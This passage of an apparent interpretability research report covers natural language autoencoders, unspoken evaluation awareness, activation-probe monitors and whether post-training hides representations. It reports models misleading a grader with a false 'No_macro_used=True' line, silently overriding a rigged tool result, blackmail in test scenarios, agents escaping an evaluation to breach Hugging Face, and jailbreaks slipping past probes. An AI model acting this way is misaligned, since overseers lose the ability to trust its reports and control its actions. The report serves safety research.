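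1. Researchers run the model under study on some text and record its activation at one token. For the Claude models they usually chose a layer two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token. It never sees the original text. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads the description, without the activation, and outputs a vector.
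4. Training adjusts both models to bring this vector closer to the original activation.

If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstructor's vector, the loss is

$$L = \|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning with $-L$ as its reward. For example, if the activation is (0.6, 0.8), the verbaliser might write two descriptions that the reconstructor turns into (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.80, so the first description gets the higher reward and training makes it more likely.

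This loss does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They ask Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the point where a text breaks off. They acknowledge that this training introduces unknown biases. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far during reinforcement learning.

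The autoencoders explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after this preparation, and 60 to 80 per cent after full training. That still leaves at least a fifth of the variance unexplained, and a rare feature could be lost there as easily as in an SAE's reconstruction error.

The two models could have developed a private code. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

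### Tracing odd behaviour to its cause

Early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript that ended in a Russian answer, the user mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions named the answer's language well before the model switched to it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

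The team suspected faulty fine-tuning data, with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This is some of the best evidence for the method, because the team could check the data without interpreting the model.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. Attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how SAE latents affect an output, supported this account.

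The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. From this timing, the team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive, though the graphs neither confirm nor rule this out.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a more worrying example. During training, the model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. In the descriptions, the line was a way to mislead a grader. The model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

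Researchers can edit a description to test whether it captures something the model uses. In a toy experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at a single token. Odd answers became much more common, and adding a random vector had less effect.

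This evidence is causal, but the experiment was fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the behaviour did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. A similar edit to a planned rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

### Evaluation awareness that the model did not express

Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave in use, but a model that recognises a test may look better or worse than it would in use. In a post on measuring alignment, OpenAI reports that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how someone will judge them) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seemed to explain part of the gap.

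Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 across seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as aware if at least one description referred to being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent.

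Measured awareness of being tested exceeded 5 per cent in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those, the model never expressed it in its text. Awareness expressed in the text exceeded 5 per cent in only one evaluation, in which the model learns that an engineer plans to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript from that evaluation, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and never mentioned the possibility of a test in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

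The 5 per cent threshold came from a comparison with real use, in which the method flagged 2 of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In both, the user was designing evaluations. With so small a sample, the background rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 to about 14 per cent, so an evaluation that scored only slightly above 5 per cent may not differ from ordinary use.

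The rule for marking transcripts also magnifies small errors. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

The team therefore treats the measure as relative. A score of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model believed it was being tested a fifth of the time.

Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it and checked whether the measure changed as expected. They built a steering vector from the difference in activations between a prompt that said the model was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't. Adding the vector raised measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness in all six, including evaluations where the model never mentioned being tested.

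They also had Claude rewrite the prompts in eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower each time, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results show that the descriptions respond to something related to testing. But adding a "testing" direction and then reading "testing" in the description doesn't establish that the model believed it was being tested on ordinary prompts. Rewriting a prompt is closer to how the model normally runs, but it also removes exam-like wording, which the verbaliser could be responding to instead of a belief.

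Nanda has described work on evaluation-aware behaviour as a good example of interpretability having an impact. The method that worked took the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, much as Anthropic did to build its steering vector. He says the work became possible only recently, with more capable models.

The blackmail evaluation also exposed a serious weakness in the measure, which came out lower than the rate at which the model said it suspected a test. This was the only evaluation where the model often said so, which gave the researchers something close to a known answer. Sampling explains some of the gap. If the relevant passage takes up 20 of 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 has only about a 22 per cent chance of including any of it. But the descriptions of tokens right next to the spoken suspicion didn't mention it either. Finding no suspicion with this tool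 is therefore weak evidence that a model was unaware of being tested.

### Invented detail and information with no words

The descriptions often contain false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a source that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant throughout training. General claims about a text's subject were more reliable than specific ones, and a claim that recurred across several tokens was more likely to be true. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to check any single claim.

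Researchers can apply these rules of thumb to claims about the text, which they can read. They can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way, and those are the claims an auditor wants. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may also add its own inferences. If an activation represented only "chemistry exam question", the verbaliser might write that someone was testing the model. The grader was meant to exclude descriptions of only a task's format, but it couldn't tell whether an explicit mention of testing came from the activation or from the verbaliser.

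Some information may have no verbal form. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoored model that can't name its own trigger, even though other methods can detect the trigger in its activations. They are unsure whether a natural language autoencoder would find such a trigger.

The method is also limited by the compute it requires. Reinforcement learning for the autoencoder on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, which rules out reading every token of a production training run. Even reading a single transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. *AI Safety at the Frontier* concludes that the autoencoders are worth using in audits before release, as a source of hypotheses to confirm with other methods.

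A simpler tool leaves less room for invention. Anthropic's July 2026 paper on verbalizable representations introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian records how much each number in one vector changes when researchers slightly alter each number in an earlier one. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one matrix per layer:

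$$\bar{J}_l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_l^{(i)}$$

Applying this matrix to an activation gives a list of tokens, which is much less expressive than a paragraph but comes from a fixed linear operation. Using gradients also fits the remedy proposed in the Apollo Research essay.

Noisy positions can distort a plain average. If three positions gave slopes of 2, 3 and 40, the average would be 15, which isn't close to any of them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens that sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and learns weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. In their tests, it found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary. The lens is still limited to concepts that correspond to tokens, so information that has no words remains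 a problem.

### What the readings say about post-training

The Claude cases show that a heavily post-trained model can represent in its activations that it is in a test, or that a grader might be fooled, without saying so in its text. These cases count against part of the strongest claim about post-training, which would be that nothing training disfavours remains readable.

But training may never have discouraged most of these states. A model rewarded by graders could benefit from representing what they want. Faulty fine-tuning data apparently caused the language switching, so in that case the tool found something that post-training had added. Evaluation awareness would be a better test if developers had penalised it and could still detect it with the autoencoder afterwards, but the Opus 4.6 experiments don't establish that.

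Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, describes misalignment that a model learns in pre-training and that post-training doesn't suppress enough. Anthropic believes this is the root cause of blackmail by Claude models in agentic tests. It expects this kind of misalignment to be less severe than others because it sees no reason for the behavior to be strategic or consistent across contexts. However, Anthropic says it is hard to be sure that training has suppressed every such pattern.

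An April 2026 Anthropic study, listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed, also found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence its outputs. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, steering the model towards "desperate" raised its rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent, and steering it towards "calm" lowered the rate to zero.

So these directions could still affect a behaviour that developers didn't want, even after post-training. But the model already showed that behaviour 22 per cent of the time before steering, so the experiment provides little evidence about behaviours that post-training has reduced to zero. Steering alone also can't show that the emotion directions came from pre-training.

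Natural language autoencoders might eventually help with that question. Anthropic usually trains them on an early post-trained version of a model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they also appear to work on the pre-trained version and on other fine-tunes. If careful tests confirmed this, developers could give the same text to a model before and after post-training, use one autoencoder to describe the activations of both versions, and look for subjects that disappear from the descriptions. They would still need to control for the verbaliser, which could be worse at describing one version's activations than the other's.

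### Monitors that run during training and use

Interest in activations has grown because models' written reasoning has become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team had moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

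Lindsey also cites incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they had no permission to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, but they may not be able to learn this from its text. OpenAI also takes the decline seriously. Its system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, describes the model's underlying alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. The post argues that OpenAI is downplaying how much has been lost.

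All this increases the need for activation monitors, but it isn't evidence that they work. A model that stops writing something down could also represent it in a form that existing probes don't detect.

The probes that Google DeepMind and Anthropic described by January 2026 detect misuse by users, which is an easier task. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) explains that both companies screen traffic with probes that need little compute, then pass suspicious cases to a language model. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer and check only the user's input, looking for requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's read all layers and check the input and response together for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the cyber tests, known jailbreaks got past every method more than 1 per cent of the time. Neither system deals with a model that learns to evade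 its probes through reinforcement learning.

OpenAI also uses probes to detect misalignment. It expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when agents running on one of its research models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes the system that OpenAI announced on 29 October. Activation probes screen the traffic first and are set to catch more real cases even if that means more false alarms. A language model then reviews what they flag, including the monitored agent's reasoning and tool use, and another agent investigates the serious cases.

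OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment (Diario TI, *OpenAI*, 2026), so it also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the traffic the probes don't flag. This sample could reveal a common blind spot but would often miss a rare one. If the probes overlooked 20 bad transcripts, the reviewer would receive one of them on average, with a $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent, chance of receiving none.

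OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewer without using the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that they raise too many false alarms there or miss too much. So OpenAI relies on reading text and actions in the setting where training is most likely to change a model's internal states.

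This affects how much credit the probes deserve for OpenAI's reported successes. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of this replay has appeared. In September the monitors took 15 minutes to detect a model that had reached the internet during a training run. If frontier runs were already skipping the probes by then, the reviewer caught that model without them.

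OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on the evaluations in the original incident, so the incident is not evidence against probes either. *Rogue AI Agents* argues that reading activations wouldn't have solved the problem anyway. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

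### When developers act on what they find

Developers use monitoring results to change how they train their models. OpenAI tracks flags for misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Anthropic monitors training episodes and uses the same tools to filter its fine-tuning data. Both practices are examples of the selection by developers discussed earlier.

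For now, much of this selection is probably based on text. If OpenAI's flags come from the system it described in October, its activation probes don't directly influence frontier runs. The probes would then be more useful as an independent check, if they still work on the finished model.

In its risk update, Anthropic treats "contamination or 'Goodharting'" as a separate risk. It also argues that, at current capability levels, misaligned behaviour that emerged in post-training would probably show some detectable signs, so training would penalise it or monitors would catch it. Penalising visible signs is reassuring only if it also removes the tendency behind them. Anthropic doesn't expect such signs in every case, and says its alignment assessment and monitoring of the deployed model don't depend on them.

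Removing the mistranslated examples from the fine-tuning data would address the cause of the language switching, and there's little reason to expect it to make the autoencoder less accurate. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest measured evaluation awareness would be riskier, because it would favour checkpoints that the autoencoder reads badly as well as those that are less aware of being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include this measure in future audits, so Anthropic may well have to decide whether to use it to choose checkpoints.

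Outsiders could judge such results better if they knew which readings of a model's internals had led developers to change its training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected training checkpoints and records of interventions in training. Those records could show how often OpenAI changed a run after a warning, and so how much selection contributed to a clean result.

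Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

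## Experiments on whether suppressed representations remain

The readings from Claude models did not show whether training had ever discouraged the states they detected. When researchers do know what a stage of training was meant to remove, they can alter the trained model's internals, or train it a little further, and see whether what seemed to be gone comes back.

### Toxic language after preference training

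Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, tried this with toxic language in GPT2-medium, a small model that was already outdated by then. They focused on the neurons in its MLP layers. Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly it fires, and a value vector $v_i$, which it writes to the residual stream:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i) \, v_i$$

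The team trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then searched for neurons whose value vectors pointed in a similar direction to the probe. Several of these neurons made insults and swear words more likely.

They then used DPO to train the model to prefer non-toxic text. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text, an automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every parameter, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. The toxic neurons fired less because tiny changes in many neurons in earlier layers added up to an offset in the residual stream.

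For example, suppose $\sigma$ is ReLU, a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0), and the activation is (0.5, 2). The dot product is 0.5, so the neuron fires. If training adds an offset of (−0.6, 0) to the activation, the dot product becomes −0.1 and the neuron stops firing, even though its weights haven't changed.

A small edit to the DPO-trained model, with no further training, raised its toxicity score back to 0.458. DPO had bypassed the components that produce toxic text but left them in place.

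The toxic neurons' weights are unchanged in this model, but the neurons are mostly inactive. If the offset were identical for every prompt, the old toxicity probe would still rank texts correctly, but its threshold would be wrong, as with Shire and Kim's frozen probes. Lee and colleagues measured the neurons and the output but didn't test the old probe on this model, so we don't know how well it would have done.

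The training was also very narrow. The researchers used their toxicity probe to generate the toxic half of the DPO pairs, so training pushed against the same direction they later studied. They suspect the changes were small and spread out because DPO discourages drift from the original model. Reinforcement learning without a drift penalty, as in Olmo 3, may change a model differently.

### Knowledge after unlearning

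Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, and leave the rest intact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B.

If a model can answer the questions again after some further training, the new training might have taught it the answers. Deeb and Roger got around this by using facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. The retraining couldn't supply the held-out answers, so if the model did better than guessing, the information must still have been in its weights. They then computed

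$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The recovery rate for facts from pre-training was at least 88 per cent with every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge.

The 88 per cent recovery rate overstates how much knowledge survived, because the tests were multiple-choice and a model can get some answers right by guessing. Suppose each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent, and the original model scores 60 per cent. A recovery rate of 88 per cent is then a score of 52.8 per cent. That is 27.8 points above guessing, compared with 35 for the original model, so about 79 per cent of the knowledge was recovered. A model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of 42 per cent. Even with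 this correction, unlearning had hidden far more knowledge than it removed.

One of the three methods, representation misdirection (RMU), disturbs the model's activations on harmful prompts. Deeb and Roger note that probes trained on RMU models are not very accurate, yet jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. This complicates the earlier table of outcomes, where the failure of every new probe was a sign of erasure. Information can be missing from the activations on one set of prompts but remain in the weights and reappear with other prompts.

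The results also suggest that unlearning is more robust for facts a model learned in a separate round of fine-tuning than for facts from pre-training. This is another reason for caution about model organisms. If late additions are easier to remove, experiments on planted knowledge will overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge from pre-training.

### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

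Both of these experiments used training designed for the purpose. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, June 2026) instead examined Meta's own post-training by comparing the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had used supervised fine-tuning and DPO, without a reinforcement learning stage.

Tam fitted a probe to the Instruct model's activations on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 of 32, it separated Republicans from Democrats with an AUC of 0.935. She then gave both models 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and measured their activations along the probe's direction. She also trained an SAE on the tweets and picked out five latents that seemed to represent political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden.

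| Measure on the 84 prompts | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of partisan scores | −0.50 to 1.25 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different SAE latents active | 706 | 244 |
| The five political latents | Active on a few prompts | Inactive on every prompt |
| Typical text | Takes a side, which varies with the prompt | Lists several perspectives |

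Tam steered both models along the anti-Biden latent, and the results seemed to confirm the difference. The base model's output called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model's output described their aims neutrally. She concludes that post-training left the partisan structure intact but cut its causal link to the output.

The probe's AUC is good evidence that the Instruct model still represents something that separates the parties, but weaker evidence that the probe's direction survived from pre-training. Showing that it survived would require a probe fitted on the base model, and Tam acknowledges that without one the base model's scores can't be interpreted as partisan.

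Some of the other evidence is less informative than it looks. Tam stresses that the political latents were at zero in the Instruct model, not just weaker, but her TopK SAE would also show a weakened latent as zero if it fell outside the top 64. Steering shifted the partisan score by the same amount in both models, which she takes as a sign of intact representations. However, this follows from the arithmetic of a linear probe, whatever the model has learned.

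In a companion paper, *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) steered the Instruct model along the full partisan direction and its output changed, so the claim that post-training severed the link is too strong. The size of the push may explain why the full direction and the anti-Biden latent had different effects. At the highest strength, the latent moved the partisan score by 1.46, compared with 12 for the full direction. Still, 1.46 is more than three times the range of the Instruct model's ordinary scores, so the model resisted a considerable push. Tam doesn't report steering with random directions, which would show how much of the base model's response was specific to politics.

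The [format] of the question also matters. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark based on politicians' social media posts, found that Llama 3.1 8B gave neutral answers 0 per cent of the time before instruction tuning and 11.4 per cent afterwards, so the Instruct model still gave a position in most cases. When neutral and unsure answers were excluded, its agreement score was 73.9 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for the base model. Post-training seems to have weakened the effect of partisan information on open-ended text, but the model can still state a political position when asked for one.

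### An ability that post-training built and partly masked

In these cases, post-training hid something the model already had. Research on introspection found a case where post-training both created an ability and hid it. The test comes from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers add a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. In half the trials they inject nothing. They therefore know the correct answer, which they don't for most questions about a model's internal states. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

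In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the test on three versions of Gemma 3 27B: the base model, the instruct model, and a copy of the instruct model with its refusal direction removed. The last two columns below come from applying Bayes' rule to their figures, given that half the trials contain an injection.

| Version | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of an injection after "yes" | Chance of an injection after "no" |
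|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | About 40% | 42.3% | 49% | 51% |
| Instruct | 10.8% | 0% | Near 100% | 47% |
| Instruct with refusal reduced | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 28% |

The base model answered yes about equally often whether or not there was anything to detect, so its answers were uninformative. The instruct model's yes answers were very reliable, but its no answers gave almost no information. Both yes and no answers from the version with reduced refusal were informative.

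The gap between the two instruct versions depends on injection strength. These figures are for a fairly weak injection, which the researchers chose because the refusal-reduced model became less coherent at higher strengths. At twice the strength, the ordinary instruct model's hit rate was about 38 per cent, still with no false alarms. Reducing refusal also helped in four other models, but less. The improvement in hit rate minus false-alarm rate was 58.2 percentage points in Gemma and 14.6 in Olmo 3.1 32B. These are the best results over several layers and strengths, so they overstate the typical gain.

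Macar and colleagues used Olmo's published checkpoints to find out when the ability to report injections appears. After supervised fine-tuning, the hit rate was 11.5 percentage points below the false-alarm rate. After DPO, it was 9.8 points above. The negative difference could occur even if the model wasn't detecting injections and denying them, because injections can make answers incoherent and the grader counted incoherent answers as "no". In their own training runs, DPO on 5,000 preference pairs produced the ability, but supervised training on the preferred responses alone did not, and neither did DPO with randomly assigned preferences. The ability therefore appeared later than most of the change in Olmo 3's evaluation-awareness directions.

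The team found features inside Gemma that push the model towards answering "no" by default. An injection activates many weaker features, which together switch off the default "no". This pattern was clear in both instruct versions and much weaker in the base model. The prompt's format therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the base model's poor results, especially as the instruct model still had no false alarms when given the same dialogue as plain text.

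The experiment supports the worry that post-training can hide an ability from anyone who relies on the finished model's answers. But post-training had also built that ability, so researchers who went back to the base model to avoid this problem would not have found it. Reducing refusal in Gemma produced a version that did better than both the base model and the normal instruct model.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found similar masking without changing any weights. They injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which usually denied that anything had happened. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to show which words the model would predict from them. This revealed clear signs of detection in the middle layers, which weakened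 in the last few. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The result fits this report's definition of suppression, but it doesn't establish that post-training caused it.

### Steering a model's claims about experience

Interventions are much harder to interpret when nobody knows the right answer. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, studied when models claim to have subjective experience. They prompted seven commercial models to keep focusing on their own act of focusing, then asked what the direct subjective experience was. The models described one in 66 to 100 per cent of trials. After any of the three control prompts, every model except Claude 4 Opus denied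 having any experience in nearly every trial.

Berg and colleagues then gave Llama 3.3 70B the same self-referential prompt, asked it whether it was conscious, and steered it with SAE latents labelled as deception or role-play. The model said it was conscious in 96 per cent of trials when they suppressed the latents and in 16 per cent when they amplified them. They suggest that, taken at face value, this implies that models may be role-playing when they deny experience and not when they affirm it, but they don't claim that it shows the model is conscious.

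On that reading, post-training taught the model to deny experience, and steering lifted the denial. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, tested 115 models and argues that developers train them to give such denials. The preference-training experiments by Macar and colleagues give some support to the idea that such training hides real information. When they trained instruct models to affirm having internal states, most became better at detecting injected concepts, with few additional false alarms. But a concept that researchers put into an activation is very different from an experience, and a trained denial can be true.

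A control result in Berg and colleagues also counts against a simple version of this reading. If the latents had been blocking a standing self-report, suppressing them should have released it after the control prompts too, but the rate of claims stayed at zero with all three. Berg and colleagues also steered the model on violent, sexual and other topics that post-training discourages, and suppressing the latents didn't increase that content. This makes a general loosening of trained restrictions unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a specific effect on denials of experience, which could have a separate mechanism.

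A second reading is that steering moved Llama from its usual assistant character to one that talks like a person, and so says it is conscious. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) offers some evidence for this from three smaller Llama and Gemma models. Steering them to assert consciousness also changed other beliefs and values, bringing their answers closer to the distribution of human answers. Removing their safety behaviour had a similar effect. A change this broad looks more like a change of character than like revealing one hidden fact.

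Berg and colleagues object that if the claims of consciousness were role-play, amplifying role-play latents should have produced more of them. This assumes that the latents' labels are accurate, but such labels may be another model's guesses, as o4-mini's were for the Llama 3.1 latents examined in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). One latent in the Berg experiment is labeled as maintaining a role by concealing an artificial nature. Amplifying it made the model more likely to deny being conscious, typically with statements like "I am a machine", which is odd if the latent represents concealing that.

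Berg and colleagues defend the labels with a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered truthfully 44 per cent of the time with the latents suppressed and 20 per cent with them amplified, so the latents evidently affect more than claims about consciousness. But these figures compare suppression with amplification rather than with the unmodified model, so suppression may not have made the model more honest. Amplification could instead have made its answers worse, for instance by making them more evasive or elaborate.

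Berg and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model imitates human descriptions of experience without representing this as pretence. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that this is what happens. It would explain why suppressing deception latents doesn't stop the claims, since there would be no deception to suppress. It doesn't by itself explain why amplifying those latents reduces the claims so much. One of the other readings has to be partly right to explain that, and the experiment can't show which.

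### What "unsuppressed" would mean

Even if post-training suppresses some representations, the base model's "unsuppressed" versions do not necessarily show what the model really believes, because a base model learns to predict text by many authors who disagree with one another. In Tam's examples, the base model continued a prompt beginning "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the voice of that conservative think tank. When the prompt began "The ACLU fights for...", the model wrote "we" on behalf of the civil liberties group. Its continuations described Medicare for All as a disaster for the American people and Donald Trump's presidency as a disaster for the environment.

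The base model has no single political opinion that post-training could have covered up. Its wide spread of partisan scores may largely reflect the variety of authors that the prompts called for. A narrower spread after post-training could mean that the model now usually writes as one character, rather than that it is hiding a view.

Berg and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which both base and fine-tuned models with 52 billion parameters agreed very consistently with statements such as "I have phenomenal consciousness." People wrote nearly all the text those models learned from, and most people would agree with that statement, so a base model that agrees is making a good prediction about human authors. If developers later train it to disagree, they might be hiding a true report or correcting a false one, and we can't tell which from the base model's answer.

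Researchers can use a base model or another earlier checkpoint to test whether a direction existed before a stage of training, or whether the model could already separate two kinds of text. They can't use it to determine which of the later model's statements are sincere. A base model may also already have had some assistant-like training, as Olmo 3's did.

### Interventions that create what they find

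Steering a model or changing its weights may also produce a state it would never have reached by itself. If adding a direction makes a model claim to be conscious, the direction is enough to cause the claim, but, as in the toy model, this doesn't show what was in the model beforehand.

Interventions can also make a model more suggestible in general. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, steered a model while asking it absurd questions, and it answered "yes" to 12 to 16 per cent of them at the most affected layer. They also asked the model if it had hands or could see the user's face. It was more likely to affirm an injected thought than these impossible experiences, which they take as a sign that it has some real access to its internal states. But steering evidently produces some false "yes" answers, so the proper baseline for a steered model's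 claims is above zero.

Several controls can help to separate revealing a state from creating one.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene with a random direction of the same size | Any disturbance would have had this effect | Macar and colleagues |
| Include trials with nothing to detect, and absurd questions | The model has become readier to say yes | Macar and colleagues; Lederman and Mahowald |
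| Train on the style of the answers without their content | Only the tone has changed | Macar and colleagues |
| Test for facts that the intervention could not have supplied | The intervention taught the model the answer | Deeb and Roger |
| Read the activations while the model is still denying the state | The state exists only once researchers prompt or steer the model to report it | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |

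As a style control, Macar and colleagues trained models to write with more emotion or to sound tentative. The emotional training made models claim more detections, but false alarms also rose sharply. The tentative training had no real effect. Using random directions in place of the refusal direction mostly left detection unchanged or made it worse, so the improvement from reducing refusal probably wasn't caused just by disturbing the model.

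The held-out facts used by Deeb and Roger are the most convincing control in the table, because a model is very unlikely to produce dozens of correct dates by accident. The toxicity experiment has no comparable control, because restoring toxic text shows that the model can still produce it, but there is no correct answer that the model must have remembered. Claims of experience also can't be checked against known answers.

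Researchers could also study the deception latents without steering, by recording whether they are active when a model denies being conscious and comparing this with ordinary true denials, such as the denial that it has hands. If the latents were equally inactive in both cases, the claim that the denials of consciousness are deceptive would lose much of its support. Researchers could then steer with random latents at similar strength and ask a range of other yes-or-no questions to test how specific the effect is to consciousness.

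Instead of using artificial directions, researchers can copy in an activation that some version of the model actually produced, as Du and colleagues did with factual statements. If copying the base model's activations on the same text restored a lost behaviour, this would show that the later model could use a state that the base model had produced naturally. The later model might no longer form that state itself, so researchers would also have to look for it in the later model's own activations on that text.

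## Pre-training checkpoints and the access needed to read them

Researchers need the base model to copy its activations into the post-trained model. Most comparisons so far have used only two versions of a model. From two versions, researchers can tell that something changed but not when, and they can't see anything that appeared and then disappeared in between. With a series of checkpoints, they can follow a representation as it forms and see which stage of training altered it.

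### Features that form during pre-training

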